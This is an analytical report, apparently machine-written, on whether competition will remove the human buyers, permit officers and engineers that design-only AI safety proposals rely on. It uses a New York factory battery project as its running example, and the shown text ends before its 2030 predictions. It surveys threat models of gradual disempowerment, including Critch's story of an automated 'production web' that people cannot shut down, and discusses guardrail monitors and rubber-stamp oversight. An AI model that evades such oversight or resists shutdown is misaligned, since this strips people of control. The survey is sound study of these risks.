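# AI agents in procurement, permitting and deployment: will competition remove the people?

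## The human steps between a design and the world

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending an offer or placing an order. Firms and governments have begun to use agents for the work between a finished design and a working plant, product or service. Procurement, the first part of that work, means finding suppliers, agreeing terms and committing money. Permitting covers applications for official permission to build or operate, and the review of those applications. A regulatory filing is a document that a regulator requires before or after a product or plant goes into use, such as a drug application. Deployment operations means putting a finished system into service, changing it and keeping it running.

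Carrying out a design can involve buying, contracting, applying, filing, building and switching on. Until recently people did nearly all of this, with software as an aid. This report calls anyone who does any of these tasks a human implementer. Human implementers matter to AI safety because several proposals for safe advanced AI depend on them. The proposals call for design-only AI, which produces designs or plans but takes no action in the world itself, and leave the rest to human implementers. If competition pushes those people out, the restriction may no longer serve its purpose.

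### A battery for a factory

Suppose a factory in a small town in New York State wants a large battery to cut its electricity bill and keep running through power cuts. An AI system takes the factory's electricity records and a site map and produces a complete design for lithium-ion units with 5 megawatts of power and 10,000 kilowatt-hours of storage, on about a quarter of an acre beside the loading yard, with wiring diagrams and a parts list. The factory is invented, but the procedure that follows is close to real practice. The state's energy authority, NYSERDA, describes most of it in the *New York Battery Energy Storage System Guidebook for Local Governments* (2026), which includes a model law that towns may adopt and alter.

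The factory's staff act first. A buyer asks several manufacturers for quotes and compares price, delivery date and warranty. The fire code narrows the choice because it requires a lithium-ion system to have a certificate that its components work safely together. The buyer and a supplier then negotiate a contract. The supplier may decline to sell, or the factory's finance director may decline to pay. Once an officer with the power to bind the company signs, the company owes the money even if the buyer misjudged the supplier. The supplier is responsible for defects to the extent that the contract and warranty provide.

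Meanwhile, the utility company has to study whether the battery can connect without making the grid less reliable, which can take several months. If the local lines are too weak, the factory, as the project's developer, pays for the upgrade. A large enough bill stops the project just as a refusal would. The utility is responsible for the grid's reliability, and the factory is responsible for the accuracy of the information it gave the utility.

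The town must give permission to build, because New York leaves standalone batteries below 80 megawatts to local authorities. The model law also requires a special use permit for batteries above 600 kilowatt-hours. The applicant and everyone who owns the land sign the application. A town officer checks that it is complete, the factory mails a notice to its neighbours, and a reviewing board holds a public hearing. Within 62 days of the hearing, the board must approve the project, with or without conditions, or deny it. The applicant is responsible for what the application states, and the board is accountable to the courts and, less directly, to the town's voters.

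The same 600 kilowatt-hour threshold also triggers more demanding safety paperwork. The factory needs results from large-scale fire tests and a hazard mitigation analysis, which describes how the battery might fail and how its safeguards would perform. It also submits an emergency plan and a plan for dismantling the battery, the latter backed by a fund or bond payable to the town. Before the town issues a building permit, a professional engineer licensed by the state must sign and seal the engineering documents. The engineer may refuse, and risks losing their licence if they seal a bad drawing.

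After battery fires in three counties, Governor Kathy Hochul convened a fire safety group in July 2023. NYSERDA now requires an independent expert review of every design that it supports with public money, in addition to the town's own review, which runs in parallel. It withholds the money from projects that fall short, according to NYSERDA's *New York's Inter-Agency Fire Safety Working Group* (2026). In New York City, the buildings department must approve the construction documents before installation, and for most types of installation the rules also call for a review by licensed engineers independent of the designer, according to *NYCDOB Issues Two New Energy Storage System Rules*.

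After construction, a licensed engineer commissions the battery, which means testing it and documenting that it works as designed and meets the code. The town receives the report before its final inspection, and the inspector may still withhold approval. The factory must also offer the local fire department training on the site before anyone switches the battery on. If the battery later catches fire, the *Guidebook* assigns responsibility for dealing with the fire to the owner, the owner's contracted emergency specialists and remote operations centre, and the local emergency services. Who pays for the fire depends on contracts, insurers and courts.

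Some of these steps have to be repeated. Batteries lose 2 to 4 percent of their capacity each year, and an owner who adds units to make up the loss has to treat them as a new installation, with new permits, a shutdown and a second commissioning.

A supplier, a finance director, a utility, a town board, an engineer and an inspector can each stop or stall a battery that none of them designed. Their checks are fairly narrow, however. The utility looks at the load on the grid, and the engineer looks at the drawings and the code. It is nobody's job to ask whether the system that designed the battery had some purpose of its own, and a fault that no code provision covers could get past all of them. Human implementers are a real obstacle to a bad design, but New York did not set up these checks with an untrustworthy designer in mind.

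### What it means to hand a step over

A step can pass to AI by degrees. Four levels of handover are enough to describe most cases, and the battery supplies an example of each:

1. **It drafts.** An AI system writes the emergency plan, and a person corrects it and sends it to the town.
2. **It recommends.** The system compares four suppliers' bids and proposes one of them. The buyer decides.
3. **It acts after a person approves.** An agent prepares the purchase order and sends it to the supplier once the buyer has clicked to approve.
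4. **It acts alone within preset limits.** An agent reorders air filters for the cooling units from approved suppliers whenever the order comes to less than $2,000, and nobody looks at the order beforehand.

The fourth level is already familiar from ordinary control software. The battery has software that controls when it charges and discharges, and another system that cuts the power if temperatures become hazardous. No person approves each of those actions. Limits differ in how much they leave to judgement. A temperature threshold leaves almost nothing, whereas an instruction to get the best price available for under $2 million leaves a great deal.

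How much work AI does is separate from whether it has the authority to commit, which is the power to bind an organisation by signing a contract, granting a permit or releasing a change. At the first two levels, an AI system might take over nearly all the hours that a purchase or an application used to need without gaining any of that authority. At the third level, the person who approves holds all the authority on paper, but how much control this gives them depends on whether they read what the agent has prepared. At the fourth level, some authority has moved to the agent, even if the sums are small. Where a law or a company's rules require a named signatory, a particular person who must sign and answer for the step, the authority cannot formally pass to an agent until someone changes the rule.

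Long before AI, one organization could draft a document while another had the authority to put it into effect. NYSERDA, for example, wrote a model law that towns may adopt, but it disclaims any liability for the text, and a town that enacts the law has to defend it. Similarly, an AI system may write every word of a permit application, but the applicant is still responsible for what it says.

The distinction also affects what competition could do, because a factory can delegate only the powers it has. Even if it lets an agent choose, negotiate and pay, the town board can still turn the project down. For people to disappear from the whole chain, several organisations would each have to hand over their own part, and they are under very different pressures. The factory has rivals, but the utility usually has a local monopoly. The town has no competitor in granting permits for its own land, though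 it may worry about losing investment to the next town.

Counting staff is therefore a poor way to tell how much control has passed to AI agents. A firm could dismiss most of its buyers but still have a person sign every order, which would cut its costs and leave its checks mostly in place. Another could keep its whole purchasing department and let an agent place orders that nobody reviews.

### Proposals that leave the acting to people

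Holden Karnofsky set out the idea of tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a research charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, "for humans to consider and use as they wish".

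Tool AI thus assumes a user who can understand what it displays and is free to reject it. Karnofsky expected that people could drop certain reviews of an AI system's proposals for collecting data once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. The best-known objection, from Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that tools come under pressure to become agents.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internal workings to make sure it reasons about nothing else. A model with no understanding of people should be much worse at deceiving them. It would also be useless for negotiating with a battery supplier or answering questions at a public hearing, so the proposal relies on somebody else to turn its solutions into products,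 but sets no standard for how wisely they do so. Hubinger saw a danger in this, because the resulting technology might make powerful AI easier to build without making it any easier to align with the aims its developers intend.

Scientist AI is the most developed of the three. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that forms theories about the world and answers questions with probabilities, but pursues no goals. In research, it would hold several competing theories and work out which experiment would best distinguish them. People would perform or simulate the experiment, and the results would go into the data for the next round. This assumes that people decide what to do with the answers and do not automate the cycle. Bengio and colleagues accept that the answers affect the world through the users who act on them, and that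 feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query would turn it into an agent.

They also had a second use in mind, as a guardrail that estimates the risk that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high. This use has since become more prominent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the question-answering core, which it calls the Predictor. To cause a catastrophe, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Such Predictors should be rare to begin with, and training does not reward a Predictor for what happens after it answers.

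The proof does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor. It also does not rule out building the Predictor into an agent, and the design allows for this. Separate code, called the scaffold, can propose actions, and the Predictor compares the odds of harm if an output goes ahead with the odds if the system abstains. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the output. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch, a job that belonged to human implementers. In this version, the Predictor and other controls around it check the action, and a person need not carry it out.

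In all three proposals, most of the safety argument is about how to build the system. The presence of people who act on its output is more of a background assumption, and none of the three explains in detail what would keep that assumption true.

Suppose the factory's designing system still only designs, but other agents take over the implementers' work. A purchasing agent orders the parts, another agent writes and files the applications, agents at the utility and the town hall review them, and one more runs the commissioning tests. It is unclear whether a limit on the designing system would still limit what happens. Reviewing agents might catch faults that a tired engineer would miss. But they might also be copies of the model that produced the design, with the same blind spots, and a process that used to take a year might leave much less time for anyone to object.

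There are three views about what will happen to the people in these steps. The first is that competition will remove them, because firms that wait for human buyers and signatories will lose to firms that do not. The second is that people will stay and keep a real power to refuse, because the law, insurers and customers will still require someone who can be held responsible for the result. The third is that people will stay in name only, signing what agents have in effect already decided.

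## The case that competition will remove the people

Most writers who expect competition to remove human implementers think that would be bad. They expect it because a firm or government that hands a decision to an AI agent benefits immediately, while much of the harm comes later or falls on others. Their argument comes from writing about AI safety and concerns economies and states in general. They mention buyers, permit officers and commissioning engineers only in passing.

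### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen made an early version of the argument in 2016, in reply to Karnofsky's idea of tool AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the speed of trading. More generally, if people take up a fraction h of the time, speeding up everything else makes the process at most 1/h times as fast.

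Suppose the factory's staff spend 72 working hours choosing a battery supplier, and a manager then takes 8 hours to approve the choice. Dropping the approval would save a tenth of the time. Once an agent can choose the supplier in one hour, dropping the approval cuts the total from nine hours to one. The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Branwen adds that a firm might even accept an agent that is worse than a person in several respects if it is much cheaper or faster.

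Branwen also thinks that people eventually stop adding anything. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's mistakes, including mouse slips.

Branwen's other reason is that systems that act learn more. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Similarly, a purchasing agent that places orders could find out which suppliers deliver late. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so with enough data it should perform at least as well as a tool.

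This second reason is a better argument against design-only AI than against human approval. An agent that acts only after a manager approves still sees how its orders turn out. It misses the results of orders the manager refused, which is probably a small loss. The case for removing the approver therefore depends mainly on time and money. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though he expects that the pressure will remain.

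### When the other side has automated too

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which a firm's suppliers and customers automate as well. It begins with software that recommends business decisions. Managers let the software run their staff directly, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They stop using banks run by people because waiting for them wastes time, and auditors lose the paper trail. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down,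 and the story ends in human extinction.

Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep the business, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. If he is right, one conscientious buyer or one strict bank can do little, because somebody else will take over the role.

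The story is an illustration, not proof, but it adds a mechanism to Branwen's argument. An automated buyer gains little from its speed if the supplier's sales manager takes days to reply. As more suppliers automate, automated buyers gain more from their speed and have more reason to avoid suppliers that have not.

The story also requires that companies that run automatically become companies that nobody controls. A company could automate every purchase and still serve its shareholders. It would escape their control only if its board also stopped checking what its systems do, perhaps because rival boards had stopped.

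### Selection, and institutions that no longer need people

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how people might stop checking the work of AI agents. At first they review it carefully. After months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". Companies then give the agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and companies that resist lose to their competitors.

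Hendrycks sees this as natural selection, which requires three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since firms adapt them to different uses and copy the ones that work. He cites the Price equation as the formal basis. In its usual form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount a purchasing agent may spend without approval, and w is the number of successors or imitators it has. The bars mark averages. The first term is positive if agents with higher spending limits spread faster. The second term covers changes from one version to the next, such as when a firm raises the limit on an agent it already uses.

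Neither term has to be positive. If insurers charge more to cover unsupervised agents, or customers avoid firms that use them, agents with low limits could spread faster, and selection would then favor keeping people involved. Hendrycks's argument also requires that autonomy be profitable even after the losses it causes, which he mostly assumes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what happens to institutions that can do without people. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people's work. Doing that work gives people influence, since officials use discretion when they apply the law and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on taxes also need productive citizens, whereas those that live on oil revenue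 can be less responsive. If AI takes over the work, people lose the influence that came from doing it, such as a town inspector's ability to refuse an order, and their influence through voting and buying weakens.

Competition could remove people from these decisions without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over investment decisions and the choice of suppliers because firms with strict human oversight will fall behind. They also expect states to face similar pressure from rival states, and firms to stop training people for work they expect to automate, which will leave those firms less choice later. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a sequence in which the first adopters do well, their competitors copy them, and boards that later try to overrule their AI systems see the share price fall.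 It is very uncertain how likely any of this is.

### Five premises

Applied to human implementers, the shared argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents become good enough to do the implementers' work.
2. They do it more cheaply and quickly than people.
3. Some firms and governments adopt them and stop requiring a person's approval.
4. Those that keep the approval lose business, investment or influence to those that drop it.
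5. Where the law requires a person, governments relax the law, because those who gain from the handover have the influence to change it or because other places have already done so.

Hendrycks gives the most support for the claim that agents will become good enough. Hardware runs far faster than neurons, firms can copy a trained system at will, and programs that reached human level at Go soon went well beyond it. AI companies are also trying to build agents because their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But this general case about ability does not show that agents can handle procurement, where success is harder to judge than in a game of Go. A battery contract can look fine for three years until a warranty claim fails, and the supplier has a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in the buyer's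 agent.

Branwen's argument is the best on cost and speed, but it deals with delay better than with mistakes. An agent that saves a week is still expensive if it buys the wrong battery. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task alongside the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing improves, while the cost of verification depends on human time and experience and is much harder to reduce. For long and risky tasks, thorough checking may eventually cost more than a firm can afford. Deploying agents without it then becomes "privately rational", because the firm keeps the savings and others bear part of the risk.

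In the same model, firms also have a reason to keep people. If a firm has to pay for the damage its agents do, unchecked work is much less attractive, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can certify and insure their results to have an advantage. They recommend that people set the aims and verify the outcomes, with machines doing the work in between. The model cannot be used to determine whether ordinary purchases are too expensive to check, though a manager can read a five-page supply contract in twenty minutes.

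People may get worse at checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and concludes that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. Users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention, and people who no longer do the underlying work forget how to judge it. A firm might then reasonably remove an approver who catches almost nothing, even though its own procedures caused the decline. The paper draws heavily on research about programmers and older kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also think that job rotation, practice and better software could counteract the effect.

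Adopting an agent and removing the person who approves its work are separate decisions, though the older texts tend to treat them as one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, separated them in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), a largely approving response to Kulveit and colleagues. He adds an explicit premise that owners will set up AI systems to act autonomously because it is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose unless some form of coordination protects them. He reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them, and replies that many owners will choose to give up control. This makes the argument clearer, but he offers little evidence that owners will make that choice.

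A pricing experiment suggests that firms might adopt agents faster if they keep a person in charge, at least to begin with. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants represent firms that competed on price over repeated rounds. Some could hand pricing to a self-learning algorithm at the start of each series of rounds, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm. The laboratory sessions were too short to show what managers would do with a veto they had not used for a year.

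*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If so, a buyer who refuses to use AI would lose their job well before a buyer who supervises it.

The claim that firms that keep human approvers lose to those that don't makes this an argument about competition, and it has the least support. Critch gives the best mechanism for it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguish the pressure to work faster inside the company from the pressure to close deals faster by preferring fully automated partners. But Branwen, Critch, Hendrycks and Kulveit all leave open how much a firm loses by keeping its approvers.

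Amdahl's law can also count against this argument. In the battery project, a finance director who takes two days to sign adds very little to the wait for the utility and the town, so a factory that dropped the signature would hardly gain on its rivals. Two days matter much more to a company that reorders thousands of parts a week or has to fix software while attackers are exploiting it. The pressure to remove people therefore probably differs a great deal between sectors.

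A factory cannot exempt itself from the town's permit, even under intense pressure. In one version of Critch's story, regulators demand more detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract those companies and grow richer, and the stricter countries follow or lose importance. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. These mechanisms are plausible, but abolishing the requirement for an engineer's seal would be a much bigger step for a legislature.

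Several writers think people would stop the process before it removed them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and the authority they have given. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats the outcome as a design choice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the trend, and leave out conflict and organised resistance. Licensed engineers and unionised permit staff, for example, would presumably resist. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a backlash, but historical analogies cannot show how strong it would be.

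Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that require human oversight, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Countries that adopted such rules would fall behind, and governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens as taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages. Citizens are unlikely to have lost much of this tax leverage by 2030, but competition between towns or countries for investment could have an effect sooner. Mowshowitz suggests that the legal requirement might also survive while the person becomes a "sock puppet" for the AI, involved in name only.

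### Predictions for 2030

None of these writers forecasts what a purchasing department or permit office will look like in 2030, though Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 40 percent chance that humanity will cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. If the five premises hold, the handover of implementers' work should be well under way by 2030. The evidence would be more agents acting without approval, rather than more agents drafting.

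If competition is removing people from procurement, agents should be negotiating and placing orders alone for much more than routine supplies, and their spending limits should rise every year. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the scale of unsupervised AI spending, which would test this directly. Automated buyers should also favour automated sellers, and firms that keep human approvers should lose market share or profit to similar firms that don't. If agents improve a great deal while their spending limits barely rise, that would count heavily against this view.

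If this view is right, we should expect permit applicants to automate first, because they have rivals and most reviewing offices do not. Officials would then face more applications than they can read, and some offices would let agents issue simple permits without an officer checking them first. Those places should attract projects, and their neighbours should copy them. We should also expect some legislatures to stop requiring a named person to sign permits or regulatory filings. If governments instead dealt with the backlog by hiring more reviewers or restricting AI-written applications, that would count against the view.

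If competition is removing people from deployment operations, we should see agents releasing most routine changes alone, with people examining a sample afterwards or stepping in when something breaks. We should also see firms respond to a serious failure by improving the agent or its automatic tests and continuing without human approvers. If firms bring the approvers back, keep them for years, and lose no customers to rivals that manage without them, then competition is not removing people from that sector.

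## The case that people will stay, in substance or only in name

Even if AI agents learn to do everything a buyer or a permit officer does, firms and governments may take decades to reorganise around them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed economies gradually and remained under human control.

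### Adoption at the speed of organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and society slowly adjusts its organisations and laws. In purchasing, a company might build a negotiating agent within months of a new model's release, and a buyer might start using it the same week. Letting the agent commit money takes longer, and a better model does little to speed this up, because the finance department has to rewrite its approval rules, the auditors have to accept a new kind of record, and suppliers have to agree to deal with the agent.

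Their main historical example is electrification. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Those figures are more than two years old, and the analogy is imperfect. A factory owner had to move walls and machines, whereas a purchasing agent is software that connects to the firm's existing ordering system. The analogy works better for what Narayanan and Kapoor call tacit knowledge, which nobody in the organisation has written down. An experienced buyer knows which suppliers' delivery dates to believe, and an agent might have to learn this separately in every firm.

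"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. An agent that learned to choose suppliers from old purchasing records could fail in the same way if the records included notes buyers had added after a delivery went wrong.

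*The Orchestration Gap* (2026) instead attributes slow adoption in complex industries to the lack of a software layer to coordinate many systems, exceptions and approvals. It proposes a design that keeps people where a decision needs authorisation. If this is right, much of the delay is an engineering problem, and software companies might solve it faster than legislatures change laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition favours the careless. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the cause. But this is a small sample, and a car crash is much more visible than a bad supply contract. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that companies have often competed by cutting safety when they could leave others to bear the harm, as in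 meatpacking, mining and steamboats. Their optimism about market forces is therefore more convincing when the buyer bears the harm, as with an overpriced battery, than when the neighbours do, as with smoke from a battery fire.

### From placing orders to supervising agents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, but they expect jobs to change a great deal. They think a growing share of all work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. Factory workers went through a similar change. They once did most of the work by hand and now spend much of their time monitoring machines and dealing with breakdowns.

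They prefer audits, alarms for unusual behaviour, strict limits on what a system can access, and reversible actions. They do not want a person to approve every action. A purchasing department run this way might let its agent place most orders alone (the fourth level of handover), while its staff set the limits and read a sample of the contracts.

That would give people real control over purchasing, but less than the proposals for design-only AI assume. If staff read one order in fifty, they will probably notice an agent that habitually overpays, but they will have a 98 percent chance of missing any particular order, including one for a dangerous component.

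The position has changed a little since 2025. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that their forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing. They argued that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, and that regulation or other outside constraints hold up the rest. They conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

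Narayanan (2026) makes the same exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers. He considers the framework correct unless such a discontinuity occurs, though he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Some forecasters think a discontinuity could come soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation in which Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, who is more cautious, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. A forecast for 2030 that assumes no discontinuity therefore leaves out a substantial risk.

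Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the newest version of this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also treat the slow steps as something to reform. While others only observe that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, perhaps with more computer simulation. This complicates the prediction that people will stay, because people who value institutions might remove some human steps that they consider a waste of time.

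### The arithmetic of what remains

Suppose a power project needs a four-year review, and drafting documents takes 20 percent of that time, or 9.6 months out of 48. AI makes the drafting five times faster, so it takes 1.92 months. As a fraction of the original time, the review now takes

0.80 + 0.20/5 = 0.84

The whole review falls by only 16 percent, to a little over 40 months. Instant drafting would save 20 percent at most.

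Amdahl's law applies here too, as does Branwen's point about the growing pressure on the remaining steps, since those steps now take 95 percent of the time, up from 80 percent. The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that AI doesn't change the remaining ones. But the reviewer might have fewer questions if the documents are clearer, or more if they are longer.

Economists use a similar formula for whole economies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links. A simple model of this kind is

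1/Y = s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + … + sₙ/xₙ

where Y is output relative to today, s is each task's share of the economy, and x is how many times more productive that task has become. Software is about 2 percent of GDP. If software became free and unlimited, its term would vanish and Y would be 1/0.98, so the economy would be only about 2 percent richer. Large gains have to wait until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

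Forecasts differ on how long that will take. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses Jones's case for a slow start. In one projection from the full growth model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses that figure to show how far economists are from AI researchers. In the model's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30 percent, because automation could arrive earlier than Jones considers.

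Weak links explain why the remaining people would matter, but not how long those people will remain. A scarce buyer who delays a large project can ask for high pay, which also gives the firm a strong reason to replace them.

The O-ring model deals with quality instead of speed. The economist Michael Kremer named it in 1993 after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, the expected value of a project is

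V = A × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where A is its value if everything goes right and each q is the probability that one step goes right. Suppose the factory's battery project would be worth $10 million and has five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success. Raising the last step, the choice of supplier, from 90 to 99 percent adds about $590,000. If AI first raises the other four steps to 99 percent, the same improvement in the last step adds about $865,000. A good buyer has become more valuable because the rest of the project is less likely to fail. David Autor made this point about automation in general in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022).

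The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to this model. A buyer who used to spread ten hours over five tasks can spend all ten on choosing the supplier once an agent does the other four. An agent that could match the buyer's work in two hours may fall well short of what the buyer can do in ten. According to the account of their work in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), tasks are then automated in groups. Firms might keep the last few human tasks for years while agents improve, and then hand over several together. But a firm might instead save the eight hours and still give the buyer only two to choose the supplier, in which case the effect disappears.

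*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* has its own model, which is less favourable to keeping people in the middle of a process. Automating a step is more useful if AI can also do the steps next to it, because it can then do them all in one go. A manager who approves the supplier between two automated steps interrupts that sequence. Once agents can handle the whole sequence well enough, a firm that keeps the approval loses the benefit of running the steps together, as well as the few minutes the approval takes.

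### People in name only

Narayanan and Kapoor favor other kinds of control over step-by-step approval, which they think loses most of the benefit of automation. They write that a system requiring such approval either "devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp" or loses to a less safe competitor. But where the law requires a person's signature, a firm cannot lawfully compete by dropping it, so the remaining outcome is that the person stays as a rubber stamp.

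A legislature can much more easily require someone to sign a document than to read it carefully. The engineer's seal on the battery drawings looks the same whether the engineer studied them for ten hours or ten seconds. Insurers and customers may also insist on a named person, because they want someone to pursue if the project fails. Until something fails, they have little way of knowing how carefully that person read the documents.

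AI also increases the number of documents. An engineer who reviews five designs in a 40-hour week can spend eight hours on each. If the firm starts producing 200 designs a week and keeps one engineer, the engineer has 12 minutes for each. The firm could hire more engineers, but a rival that did not would have lower costs. Under that competitive pressure, an engineer would still sign each design but would not have enough time to read it.

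Careful checking may also look wasteful to the firm. Suppose one purchase order in 500 contains a serious mistake and a proper check takes ten minutes. Finding one mistake then takes about 83 hours, which costs $5,000 at $60 an hour. That is worth paying for battery contracts but not for air filters. On most days the checker finds nothing, but everyone sees the delay. And if people lose the skill to judge work they no longer do, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, even careful checks will become less useful.

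This outcome is plausible partly because nobody has to win a political fight for it to happen. The legislature keeps its safety rule, the firm gets the speed it wants, and the engineer keeps a salary. Mowshowitz uses the term "sock puppet" to describe the same arrangement from the AI's side.

Legal services already have some of the conditions that could keep people involved. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) warn that rules on who may practise law could keep consumers from using AI. Faster drafting may also just give opposing lawyers more to answer. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of their argument adds a third bottleneck, the errors of human oversight. Lawyers who skim let mistakes through, but checking everything slows the work to human speed.

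The signatory does have reasons to resist. Engineers can lose their licences, and some would refuse to seal 200 designs a week. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor count malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation as overlapping protections against careless use of AI. They cite a survey in which only about 12 percent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. But unlike a doctor seeking a second opinion, someone who spends all day approving an agent's orders may have no opinion of their own to compare.

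A quick review can also be a good one. If software highlights the three contract clauses that differ from the firm's standard terms, a buyer might learn more in five minutes than from an hour reading the full text. Even nominal approval is somewhat better than none, because a signatory who rarely refuses still has the legal power to do so. After a scandal, a town could tell its officers to go back to reading what they sign, if it still had officers who knew what to look for.

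### What 2030 would look like

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios for specific years. When people asked them in 2025 what 2027 would be like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". The predictions below apply their reasoning, and the reasoning about rubber stamps, to the human implementers.

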